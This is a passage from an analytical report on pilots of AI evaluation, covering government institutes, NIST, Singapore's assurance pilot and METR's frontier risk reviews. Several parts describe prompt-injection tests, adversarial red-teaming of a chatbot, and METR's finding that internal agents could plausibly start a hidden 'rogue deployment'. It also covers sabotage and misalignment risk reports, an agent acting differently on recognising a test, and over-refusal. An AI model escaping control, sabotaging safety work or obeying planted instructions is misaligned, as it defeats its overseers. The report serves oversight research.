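In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Two judge models disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 41% of the tasks, depending on the judge and the language. In one set of 25 English tasks, an outsider had planted malicious instructions in material the agent had to read. The annotators passed one of the agents on 84% of these tasks, while a judge model passed it on 28%.

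Annotators also disagreed about the same record of an agent's actions, sometimes because nobody had settled what counted as safe. For example, it may be unclear whether an agent can send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. Seah and colleagues recommend deciding such cases for each task before testing starts. That seems right, but it requires much more drafting than a one-line requirement that agents protect personal data.

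Some of the scores would have been questionable even if the evaluators had agreed perfectly. When the user's own request was harmless, the agents scored better in Farsi than in English, including when someone had planted malicious instructions. Canada's institute suspected that the agents weren't good enough at Farsi to carry out the planted instructions, and it expects them to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves. If the institute's suspicion is right, the test partly recorded incompetence as safety, which is a failure of construct validity.

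The simulated tools also led some agents to notice that they were in a simulation. One of them went ahead with creating a fake identity while advising responsible use of such exercises. A model that recognises a test may therefore behave either better or worse than it would in real use.

The cybersecurity part measured repeatability more directly. The UK, the EU and Australia gave two open models 10 attempts at each of 119 hacking exercises. On Intercode, the easier benchmark, one model solved 49% of the 79 tasks on some attempts but not others, and the other model 57%. A criterion therefore has to include the number of attempts a model gets. A model that solves a task 30% of the time will probably fail on a single attempt, but has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten (1 − 0.7^10). For a limit on dangerous abilities, the ten-attempt figure is probably the relevant one, because an attacker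 can also retry.

The institutes tested the effect of varying the settings. Changing the prompt, removing a tool or doubling the amount of text the model could use made little difference. Raising the temperature, which controls how random the output is, made one of the two models perform worse. This was Model E according to the detailed analysis but Model F according to the summary of findings. Prompting mattered more on SQuAD2.0, where it changed the score by more than nine points. Drafters therefore can't assume they know which settings to fix before someone has tried the particular test.

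Faults in the test environment affected the results more. A keyword search found signs of them in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one task, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of the ten attempts to fail. A better agent would probably have worked around many of these faults, so they don't explain every failure, but they made the models look less capable than they were.

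### What the institutes agreed on

The network's members turned this experience into guidance in two stages. In February 2026 they listed eight points of consensus, set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Most are uncontroversial. For example, evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and include estimates of uncertainty. Their July 2026 guidance is more specific, and several of its recommendations address problems that arose in the joint exercises.

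The most useful guidance for drafters separates scoring answers from generating them. Members agreed that evaluators who compare models should always score answers the same way. The prompts and settings used to generate the answers may differ, depending on whether the aim is to compare models under equal conditions or to find the most each can do. Output parsing is part of scoring, so the rule covers some of the GSM8K gap. The SQuAD2.0 gap came from generation, so a standard that only told evaluators to follow the guidance would still leave the choice of prompts and settings to whoever ran the test.

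Members also want evaluators to adjust their prompts on one part of a benchmark, typically 70–80% of the items, and report results only from the rest. Otherwise an evaluator can keep adjusting the prompts until they suit the questions being scored. Scoring fewer items makes close decisions harder. With a quarter of GSM8K, or about 330 problems, the standard error of a 95% score is 1.2 points, compared with 0.6 for the full set, so a model would need to score about 97.5% before an evaluator could be confident that it had passed.

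Evaluators should keep complete logs, including the judge model's, and record which company's servers ran the model, because the same model can perform differently on different servers. They should compare any judge model's judgments with people's on a sample of answers, although the guidance sets no minimum level of agreement. They should also compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. This comparison could well have caught a fault like Singapore's, but an evaluation provides little check on the developer if the evaluator keeps debugging until the scores match.

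The guidance covers automated tests of what a model can do, using existing benchmarks. It does not cover how to build a test, deliberate attempts to break a model's safeguards, how likely a model is to misbehave, or how much a model helps a person carry out a task. It mentions agents only briefly. It also excludes the interpretation of results, so it offers no help with setting a pass mark.

In February, members left open the question of what evaluators with limited budgets should do first, along with four others: whether every test needs a theory of how the thing measured leads to harm, how much to publish, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole systems instead of models. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes answers that three institutes have since published to some of these questions. Canada's institute,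 for example, argues for as much openness as possible while holding back material such as weapons-related test items. These are the views of individual institutes, not an agreed position. The network plans to work on agents next.

### NIST's pilot of three kinds of testing

NIST tested finished applications instead of bare models in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Five organisations submitted seven applications for the pilot, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, NIST AI 700-2). The applications were chatbots for harmless tasks that stood in for more serious ones. One had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, as a substitute for protecting private or dangerous information. Another planned meals around dietary restrictions, and a third planned trips without inventing facts.

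Each scenario had three levels of testing. In model testing, evaluators sent a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used the application for the task and stopped when they had what they needed. Seven annotators then labelled 508 dialogues, and the red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires. For instance, red teamers reported how many of their attacks had worked, and field testers rated the accuracy and completeness of the information.

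The annotators judged whether an application had broken a rule, either by giving out forbidden information or by withholding permitted information. Without calibration, they answered yes 185 times, no 445 times and "can't tell" 111 times. In the calibrated set, they answered yes 49 times and no 218 times, with no undecided cases. The share of definite answers that were violations was 29% in the uncalibrated set and 18% in the calibrated one. Some of that drop may come from a different mix of dialogues, but a standard that relies on human annotators should probably specify their training as well as the questions they answer.

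NIST combined evaluation results in measurement trees, which Greenberg, Hall and colleagues explain in *Branching Out* (2025). The raw data sit at the bottom of the tree. At each level above, a formula combines the results below it, until one number remains at the top. The choice of formula can change that number. If one branch has the values 1 and 3 and the other has 2 and 2, averaging at every level gives 2 at the top, while taking the maximum gives 3.

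NIST (2025) published example scores for three applications on a scale of 0 to 10, where higher scores mean more risk. The last row is a recalculation with averages.

| | Trip planner | TV series | Meal planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall, as published | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |
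| Overall, if averaged | 1.99 | 3.38 | 4.16 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each has a different application and task. Within each column, the published overall score equals the highest of the three levels. This is reasonable for safety, since one bad result may be enough to matter, but a different method can change the result. Under a limit of 5, the meal planner would fail by the published method but pass if the three levels were averaged.

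The pilot also showed that the three levels are not interchangeable. The fixed prompts gave the meal planner its worst score and the trip planner its best, so an evaluator who used only those prompts would have judged the meal planner too harshly and the trip planner too leniently, compared with what happened when people used them. In field testing, users also rated the television application as riskier than the annotators did (5.00 against 3.58) and the trip planner as less risky (1.67 against 3.06).

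Greenberg and colleagues consider trees without estimates of uncertainty better for describing systems than for comparing them. Even with such estimates, many systems would have no clear order. Under their definition, one tree ranks above another only if it scores at least as high at every point, and two real applications will often each score higher at some points. NIST also decided only after testing which answers would count towards the overall score. In future, it plans to decide this before testing and to add estimates of uncertainty.

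The overall score measures what NIST calls "validity", or how well an application's output met the requirements of its intended use. An application can score well on this even if the test itself has poor validity. Field testing comes closest to real use, but NIST gave people their tasks and asked them afterwards how likely they were to cook the recommended meal. Those answers don't show whether anyone with an allergy became ill. The network's joint exercises didn't compare scores with later harm either.

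No company stood to lose anything from a bad score in these trials. The institutes mostly tested openly available models, which they could do without a developer's help. The five organisations in NIST's pilot chose to submit their applications, and NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* rules out using the programme for oversight or certification. Singapore's separate trial with deployers is better evidence of whether companies would adopt a test.

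## Pilots with companies that deploy AI applications

From February to May 2025, outside testing firms examined 17 generative AI applications in Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot. Nine were in full use, seven were in use by a limited group, and one was still in testing. The organisers were the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that develops Singapore's digital economy, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. According to IMDA's *Singapore announces new AI Safety initiatives at the global AI Action Summit* (2025), the organisers wanted to shape future standards, help the market for third-party testing grow and give practical input to AI governance frameworks.

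The pilot's main report, by AI Verify Foundation (2025), lists five ground rules:

1. The application uses at least one large language model, or a model that also handles other media such as images or sound.
2. It is live or intended to go live, not a proof of concept.
3. The exercise consists of technical testing, not checks on whether the company follows its procedures.
4. The tester examines the whole application, not just the model inside it.
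5. The tester is a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application.

None of these rules specifies what to test or what result is good enough. No draft standard existed yet, and the organisers hoped to learn what one should contain by watching what companies did. The pilot can therefore show what companies test when they choose for themselves, but not whether they could meet a particular criterion.

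### How the pairs chose their tests

The 17 deployers came from 10 industries, including banking, healthcare and technology. Five were actually suppliers that planned to sell the application to business clients. Some deployers found their own testers, and the foundation matched the others with testers. There were 16 testing firms, although one only gave advice. Two of the applications had two testers each. About half of the 33 organisations were based in Singapore, and the rest were in eight other places.

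Each pair had to choose the risks to test, a metric for each risk, the test data and a way of judging the output. One pair tested MIND Interview, a hiring tool that scores job applicants' answers. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI-enabled Candidate Screening and Evaluation (HR)* (2025), one risk was that the tool would favour one sex or race. The tester, Fairly AI, invented applicants who differed in sex and race but gave identical answers. Its metric was the impact ratio, which compares one group's results with those of the most favoured group. The pair required a ratio of at least 80%, a long-standing rule of thumb in US employment law.

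Inaccurate output was a priority for 15 of the 17 applications. Unsafe content and breaches of industry rules came next, with nine applications each. Because no public benchmark covers a particular bank's internal documents, the pairs rarely used ready-made benchmarks except to test for general problems such as toxic content.

Many pairs needed 50 to 100 hours of work in total, spread over two to four weeks, and a few needed hundreds. Deciding what to test and how to test it left them little time to run the tests. Most pairs used only a few hundred test cases.

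### A hospital's report summaries

Changi General Hospital built an application that reads doctors' colonoscopy reports and laboratory reports on the tissue samples. It extracts eight key facts, such as the number and size of the polyps, and uses US guidelines to recommend when the patient should come back. The hospital hoped eventually to use it without a person checking every summary.

According to AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025), the hospital worried mainly about wrong facts and about recommendations that depart from the guidelines. It also doubted the automatic score it had been using to check the summaries. Standard scores of this type may weight every fact equally, although a wrong polyp count can make the whole summary useless.

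The tester, SoftServe, turned the guidelines into a short computer program. SoftServe then tested the application on about 100 anonymised past reports for which medical experts had supplied the correct answers. One test compared the application's eight facts with the experts' facts, and another compared the recommendations. Both comparisons followed fixed rules, so SoftServe didn't need a judge model.

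The hospital and SoftServe kept the scores confidential but published some observations. The most useful is that the application sometimes got a fact wrong but still gave the right recommendation, because several criteria can lead to the same recommendation. Testing only the final recommendation would have missed these mistakes, which could lead to a wrong recommendation for another patient. Extracting the facts one at a time also appeared to be much more accurate than extracting all eight at once.

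The experts found it hard to write scoring rules for every case, and SoftServe's program lacked rules for a few unusual ones. Busy doctors also had little time to label more reports whenever someone improved the application. The work took only about 30 hours, but 100 reports can't represent everything the hospital sees. By the small-sample formula used earlier for pilots, an application with a perfect score on 100 reports could still make errors in up to about 3% of cases. With the 1,000 reports suggested for a future test, that limit would fall to 0.3%.

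### An airport's chatbot

Changi Airport's chatbot, AskMax, answers the public's questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport. The airport worried about harmful replies, invented facts and over-refusal, which is when the chatbot declines a reasonable question that it has the information to answer. AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) describes how two firms divided the work.

PRISM Eval attacked the chatbot with about 27,000 prompts in six categories, including hate, illegal activities and manipulation. Its software adapted each attack to the chatbot's replies. A judge model scored the replies from −2 for a complete refusal to +4 for detailed harmful information, and a score of 3 or more counted as a successful attack.

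Guardrails AI instead simulated ordinary travellers in about 100 conversations per topic. It used three automated judges, one each for invented facts, toxic language and over-refusal. The judge for invented facts split every reply into separate claims and looked for each one in the airport's own information. Staff then checked a sample of the judges' decisions.

Neither firm's scores are public. PRISM Eval measured the average number of steps it took to get a harmful reply, but no accepted threshold exists for a public chatbot. The firm compared AskMax with bare language models, a poor comparison because AskMax has filters and its own store of information. The airport judged the results against its own expectations. A criterion that public chatbots must be "sufficiently robust" would have the same problem.

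The pilot also had more ordinary, practical difficulties. The chatbot's developer spent about a week connecting it to PRISM Eval's software, and the airport and PRISM Eval each put in about 50 hours. PRISM Eval then upgraded its platform in the middle of the pilot, which broke the existing scripts. Guardrails AI needed three or four rounds of adjustment before its judges' decisions matched the criteria it had discussed with the airport.

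The testing priorities also changed midway, after Guardrails AI noticed patterns in the early conversations. Changing them is sensible when the aim is to improve a chatbot, but in a pass-or-fail test it would let the parties shift the testing towards or away from the chatbot's weak points after seeing them.

### What the participants learned

The organisers drew four main recommendations from the 17 cases, covering context, test data, looking inside the application, and judge models. They also stressed that human experts are needed throughout.

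The same model can be safe in one application and unsafe in another. The testing firm Resaro found that a model could pass or fail tests for invented facts depending on the system around it. Local norms matter too. AI Verify Foundation's *Assure.ai Customer Service Chatbot* (2025) describes a chatbot for Malaysia whose supplier wanted to avoid offending racial and religious groups. It reports a grey zone between acceptable and unacceptable replies that depends on the country's customs and law.

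Finding suitable test data was difficult in 13 of the 17 cases. The Malaysian chatbot's supplier solved the problem by writing 68 starting prompts, which the tester, AIDX, turned into 680 attacks using ten methods. This saved time and made the test more relevant. But it also let the company under test choose the topics, and a less conscientious company could leave out topics its chatbot handles badly.

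Human experts were necessary at every stage, from choosing the risks to interpreting the results, and AI Verify Foundation thinks companies underestimate how much of the experts' time testing takes. The foundation's *Productivity Co-pilot* (2025), for example, describes a Singapore government agency's test of an assistant that summarises documents for its staff. The assistant often drew conclusions that the documents didn't state, and without someone who knows the work, testers can't easily tell the useful ones from the unfounded ones.

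Judge models were almost universal, with 13 users according to the main report's table and 14 according to its text. The participants advised checking the judges against human decisions and continuing to monitor them. AI Verify Foundation's *Public Road Safety Chatbot* (2025) calls the method viable but unreliable without additional safeguards. This fits the mistakes judge models made in the government institutes' joint exercise, which also included Singapore.

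### Problems with the design

These lessons are plausible but are mostly practitioners' impressions. IMDA and the foundation did not seek access to the test results, so they can't say how many applications did badly or how many improved afterwards. Confidentiality probably made companies more willing to join, but it also means that anyone setting a pass mark lacks the most useful evidence.

The participants were volunteers who chose their own tests. Seventeen companies would be a small sample even if the organisers had picked them at random, and relying on volunteers makes the results look more favourable. The pilot shows that some companies will accept outside testing when they choose the tests and keep the results. It doesn't show whether they would accept a test written by someone else, because nobody asked them to take one.

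There was no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether outside testing made the applications safer than the companies' own testing would have. The organisers also missed an easy way to check repeatability. AskMax had two testing firms, but they ran different tests. If both had also run the same test, drafters would have learned whether the choice of tester affects the result.

The testers had a commercial interest in the conclusion that applications need more testing. Guardrails AI's *Testing Changi Airport's Chatbot* (2025) presents the company's case as an advertisement, inviting readers to book a demonstration of the product it used. Not all of the advice was self-serving, though. Resaro argued for limiting tests to what the risks justify, and the main report recommends cheaper alternatives to using models as judges where those alternatives work. The fifth ground rule was also a weak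 guarantee of independence because it did not exclude firms with existing business ties. The tester of the government assistant was already an "industry partner" of the agency that deployed it.

The government had an interest too. The first of the pilot's three stated beliefs is that generative AI can do great good if organisations adopt it at scale, and IMDA's job includes promoting that adoption. This interest doesn't discredit the findings on accuracy, because an agency that wants adoption has good reason to want applications that work. But the ground rules didn't assign anyone to ask whether an application should be in use at all.

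### From the pilot to the Starter Kit

IMDA drew on the pilot's findings for its Starter Kit, a set of voluntary guidelines for testing applications. The consultation draft covered four risks: hallucination (invented or incorrect facts), undesirable content, disclosure of private data, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts, which are written to override an application's safeguards. More than 60 companies sent feedback. Version 1.0, published as IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), added bias in decision making, which the hiring tool's tester had examined in the pilot.

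| Finding or request from the pilot | What happened to it |
| --- | --- |
| Risks depend on how a company uses the application | Became the first step: identify the relevant risks and set thresholds |
| Ready-made test data rarely fits | Became advice on building test sets, with suggested sizes |
| Correct output can hide faults inside | Became "component testing" of the application's parts |
| Judge models need human checks | Became advice that experts review a sample of their decisions |
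| Two testers should get the same result | Partly met, through recommended benchmarks for common situations |
| Public chatbots lack a common threshold | Each organisation still sets its own |
| Testing firms should have accreditation | Not among the immediate actions that IMDA and the foundation announced |

Most of the guidance that came from the pilot is about how to test. For example, IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. The pilot required outside testers, but IMDA did not make this a general requirement, since it also wrote the kit for companies' own testing teams.

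IMDA rejects a universal pass mark because a medical application needs to be more accurate than a general enquiry service. This is a good argument against using one number for everything, but it doesn't rule out a pass mark for a particular type of application, such as public chatbots. The kit sets a few firm limits. An application must have no failures on a benchmark of known prompts for illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material, and must meet any threshold set by law. Otherwise, a company can compare its application with human performance, similar products, the underlying model or an earlier version. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, by default requires 95% of replies to be safe.

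Companies should set their thresholds before testing, so that they don't adjust them to fit the results. IMDA still allows companies to lower a threshold later with proper justification, for instance if another safeguard would catch the errors. But the company that wants to launch the product also decides whether the justification is good enough, so the threshold is a weak constraint.

At least one mistake passed from the pilot into the guidelines. In a guest article in the main report, a co-founder of Guardrails AI wrote that it takes about 10,000 prompts to catch, with 99.99% confidence, a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. IMDA repeats the figure in a footnote to the guidelines. Running 10,000 prompts gives only a 63% chance of seeing such a failure at least once (1 − 0.9999^10,000), and 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000. The co-founder used the number to argue that brute-force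 testing is impractical, and the correct number strengthens that argument. But a company that used the 10,000 figure to plan a safety test would run about a ninth of the tests it needed.

### The Sandbox

On 7 July 2025 the organisers turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Testing lasts up to three months, and the parties then publish a case study without the test results. MLex's *Singapore announces global AI-assurance sandbox* (2025) reports that the programme expanded to cover AI agents and risks such as data leaks and malicious instructions hidden in prompts.

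The Sandbox is closer to a trial of draft criteria than the pilot was, because participants now have a text to try, the Starter Kit. They don't have to follow it, but AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) asks them to explain which parts they considered irrelevant and why. If many companies skip the same test, it is either unnecessary or too expensive. IMDA will need to find out which, since companies have an obvious reason to call an expensive test irrelevant.

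The Sandbox retains some of the pilot's weaknesses. Results stay confidential, and testers may use it to win paying customers, particularly if they have already done one test for free. The organisers said in 2025 that they were working towards paying part of deployers' testing fees, which could bring in companies that couldn't otherwise afford the tests. Regulators can observe unless a participant keeps them out, and the programme offers no regulatory approval. Taking part gives a company practical help and publicity, but no assurance that a regulator will accept its tests.

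### Trials in the EU and the UK

In April 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI published a draft list of questions that organisations could use to assess whether their own AI was trustworthy. The questions covered seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy and transparency. More than 350 organisations gave feedback during a pilot in the second half of 2019, through an online survey, interviews and other channels.

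The group published a revised list in July 2020, along with a web tool for filling it in. The new version included an instruction to consider the effects on people's fundamental rights before starting, and organisations could select the questions relevant to their system. It kept the seven requirements and remained a voluntary self-assessment. The pilot reached about twenty times as many organisations as there were deployers in Singapore's pilot, and it led to changes in the list. But answering questions about one's own system is much easier than letting an outsider test it, so the higher participation is weak evidence of willingness to accept third-party evaluation.

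The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) launched its AI Airlock programme in 2024 and chose five medical AI products for the first round. The companies worked directly with the regulator on problems such as how to detect invented facts, how to explain a system's output to doctors and how to monitor a product after its release. A second round, with seven products, followed in 2025.

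AI Airlock did not begin with a single draft for companies to try, so there is no before-and-after text to compare. Its findings go to the MHRA and to a national commission, set up in 2025, that advises on new rules for AI in healthcare. Five products are too few to show how common a problem is, but the regulator saw the difficulties for itself, whereas Singapore's organisers relied mainly on what participants chose to report. The smaller trial may well be more useful for a criterion that will eventually decide whether a product can be sold.

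## Pilots with frontier AI developers

Medical AI companies have to satisfy the MHRA's rules before they can sell, so they have good reason to let the agency observe them. Evaluators of frontier models have had no comparable leverage over developers, who can use a new model internally for months before outsiders know what it can do. Most of what evaluators have learned inside these companies comes from pilots the companies agreed to join.

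METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the main pilot with frontier AI developers. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape their developers' control. It published its findings on 19 May.

### How METR ran the assessment

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought (the notes a model writes to itself while working on a problem). Each company also filled in a questionnaire about what its model could do, how its staff used and monitored AI agents, and how fast progress was. Much of this information was not public.

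METR also ran its own tests. Its *Progress Report* (2026) lists six benchmarks, four of them METR's, and eight open-ended challenges, including one to work out how to mimic sunlight.

METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report within those limits. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy. It made minor edits in response to their comments but did not ask for their approval.

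METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They lacked the means to make one highly robust against the company's efforts to find it and shut it down.

Nine weeks passed between the end of the assessment and publication. That is quick for a process involving four competing companies, but at the doubling rate METR measured later in the year, the length of tasks that models can handle would grow by about half in that time.

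METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. It had apparently not published a second report by 5 December. Neither its home page nor *Updates*, a dated list of its publications up to 5 November, includes one, but this is weak evidence because neither includes the first report either. Until there is a second round, nobody can say whether the process works routinely or only as a one-off with unusual effort from the companies' staff.

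### Why METR assessed companies instead of models

Most outside testing covers one model shortly before its public release, so it misses what the developer has already done with the model internally, such as letting it write code for the company's own systems. METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 persuaded it to extend risk assessment across the industry, and it was already planning to assess each developer as a whole (METR, 2025).

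Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give the fullest argument for this approach. They describe four ways in which an audit can be right about the thing it examined and wrong about the company:

- The auditor examines the best-behaved system while a riskier one runs elsewhere in the company.
- The company changes a filter, a tool or a setting after the audit, so the audited system is no longer the one in use.
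- Each part is safe alone, but the parts are unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm when software links many of its actions.
- The public product is secure, but the servers that store the model are not, and a thief can run the stolen model without any of the product's safeguards.

The first two are serious problems for the pre-release test in the EU's code of practice, however many days the evaluator gets. More time with one model doesn't show the evaluator what other models the company is running.

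A drawback of periodically assessing a whole company is that a bad result has no obvious consequence unless the standard specifies one. When a model does badly on a test before release, the obvious consequence is that the company delays the release. METR's pilot specified no consequence, so nobody was obliged to act on its finding about rogue deployments.

### What the companies could keep back

Under some of its earlier agreements, METR had to submit evaluation reports to the company for review and approval. None of the four companies had that right over the public Frontier Risk Report. This matters more than any single fact the companies disclosed, because when a company can veto reports, readers can't tell how many unfavourable ones it stopped, which makes even the favourable ones hard to interpret.

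Letting companies leave silently brought back part of the same problem. Any company could leave before approving the use of its non-public information, and METR would not announce the departure. As a hypothetical example, suppose five companies have risk scores of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 9, for an average of 4.2. If the company that scored 9 sees its private report and leaves, the published average falls to 3, and readers have no reason to suspect that a company is missing.

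There is no evidence that any company left the pilot without this being disclosed, but outsiders have no way to check. METR's home page lists Amazon, along with the four participants, among the companies with which it has piloted frontier risk assessments, but that may well refer to separate work. In a later round, METR could make withdrawals easier to detect by publishing the number of companies that started, although there are so few frontier developers that even the number might reveal which company left.

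Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement. Some interesting supporting detail was removed without a note.

METR openly says that it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and that this affected both the design of the pilot and its decisions along the way. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Leaving out weak claims is normal caution, but METR doesn't describe doing the same with weak claims that were flattering. Without comparisons, buyers and regulators can't use the report to tell which of the four companies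 is the riskiest.

METR says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, and it wants clearer rules next time about what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

### Two earlier trials with less access

In 2024 the OECD piloted a questionnaire for AI developers. The G7 governments had agreed a voluntary code of conduct under the Hiroshima Process and wanted companies to report in a common format on how they followed it. Twenty organisations in ten countries answered a draft between July and September, and the OECD revised the questions before launching the final framework in February 2025. Like the EU's earlier trial of a self-assessment list, the pilot could show which questions companies found unclear, but not whether their answers were true.

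In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, each using tests it had chosen. Each relaxed some of the safeguards around its own models so that the other's tests would work, and both published their results on 27 August. On OpenAI's tests for invented facts, Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more of them and got more wrong. A standard that used such a test as a criterion would have to specify how to count refusals, because if only wrong answers counted, a model could pass by refusing almost every question.

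A rival developer counts as a third party and has skills and computing power that many evaluators lack. But it gains when the other company looks bad, and it may lose if its tests provoke harsh ones in return. An exercise with only two companies can't show which pressure is stronger. Both companies had also released newer models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, by the time the results came out. The exercise is stronger evidence that competitors can agree on access than that they would make good regular evaluators.

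### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic began a different kind of pilot in 2025, in which the developer argues in writing that its models are safe enough and an outsider checks the argument. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot as practice for obligations that the company might later adopt under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing dangerous capabilities.

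The report argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by the model itself that could contribute to a later catastrophe. It covered nine ways this might happen, such as a model tampering with safety research or with the training data of its successors.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a critique by one of its own teams and samples of its test data. METR also interviewed key employees and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report or its evidence. Anthropic filled in an "assurance checklist" to confirm the assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on. METR had used a similar list for GPT-5, so this step was already becoming a template. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers.

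For each major claim, METR separately rated whether Anthropic had provided enough information, whether its reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. METR raised 17 minor and 6 significant issues in an earlier version of the review. The published version has 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had corrected its report. METR agreed that the risk was low.

METR also judged Anthropic's redactions, asking among other things whether they were justified and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise some of the redacted evidence about how its models differed in capability, and Anthropic did so. A standard could usefully copy this procedure, because it gives readers an outside opinion on the redactions without revealing the redacted material.

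Two more reviews followed in spring 2026. In March, METR (2026) examined a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating AI research. In both cases, METR reviewed the original text and Anthropic's planned changes, and published both reviews with an appendix on the differences. Readers could therefore see what the outside review had changed, which is rare among the pilots described so far.

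The next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was more critical. It examined part of a report from August 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and much less on safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

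Anthropic would have met a criterion that only required an outside reviewer to agree that risk is low, both in October 2025 and in October 2026, even though METR had become much less satisfied with the case for that conclusion. Drafters should ask reviewers to judge the risk and the evidence separately, as METR's 2025 ratings did. The judgment of the evidence gives early warning, because an argument that risk is low due to a model's limited abilities weakens with each new model.

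### More access, and more redactions

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. METR had proposed its own terms, including private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

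On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can dispute these redactions publicly without revealing what they cover.

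Anthropic is developing three tiers for external evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access than METR but have similar rights to publish. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio works in the lowest tier. Its own policy bars developers from redacting unfavourable results, but Anthropic could in principle block publication of an entire review. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review.

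Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants public accountability but can't publish everything relevant, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The solution is to let evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. How well this works depends on how much of their reasoning is published too.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, reports an 11-week review of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions and state that the redactions mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

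ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's defence of the redactions. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That risk is real, and METR's subject made it unusually acute, but a company could give the same reason for hiding almost anything about its research. Brundage and colleagues suggest sending full reports to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator could then check whether the redactions were justified without competitors seeing the redacted material.

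METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows why outside judgement matters. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If a standard attached extra duties to such a threshold, whether those duties applied could depend on who decided when a model had crossed it.

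Access and publication rights did not improve steadily over the year:

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | Company's control over the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Internal models with raw reasoning, and non-public information | No veto; could redact its own information or leave silently |
| Misalignment review, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto and redaction, neither of them used |
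| Research speed-up assessment, 5 November | Extensive internal data and staff interviews | Could redact any non-public information, and removed a lot |
| Embedded team, announced 15 October | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute |

The October review had the least access of the four and the strictest formal terms, because METR had agreed to it before the new arrangement. Nobody has yet seen how the embedded team's terms work when METR and Anthropic seriously disagree.

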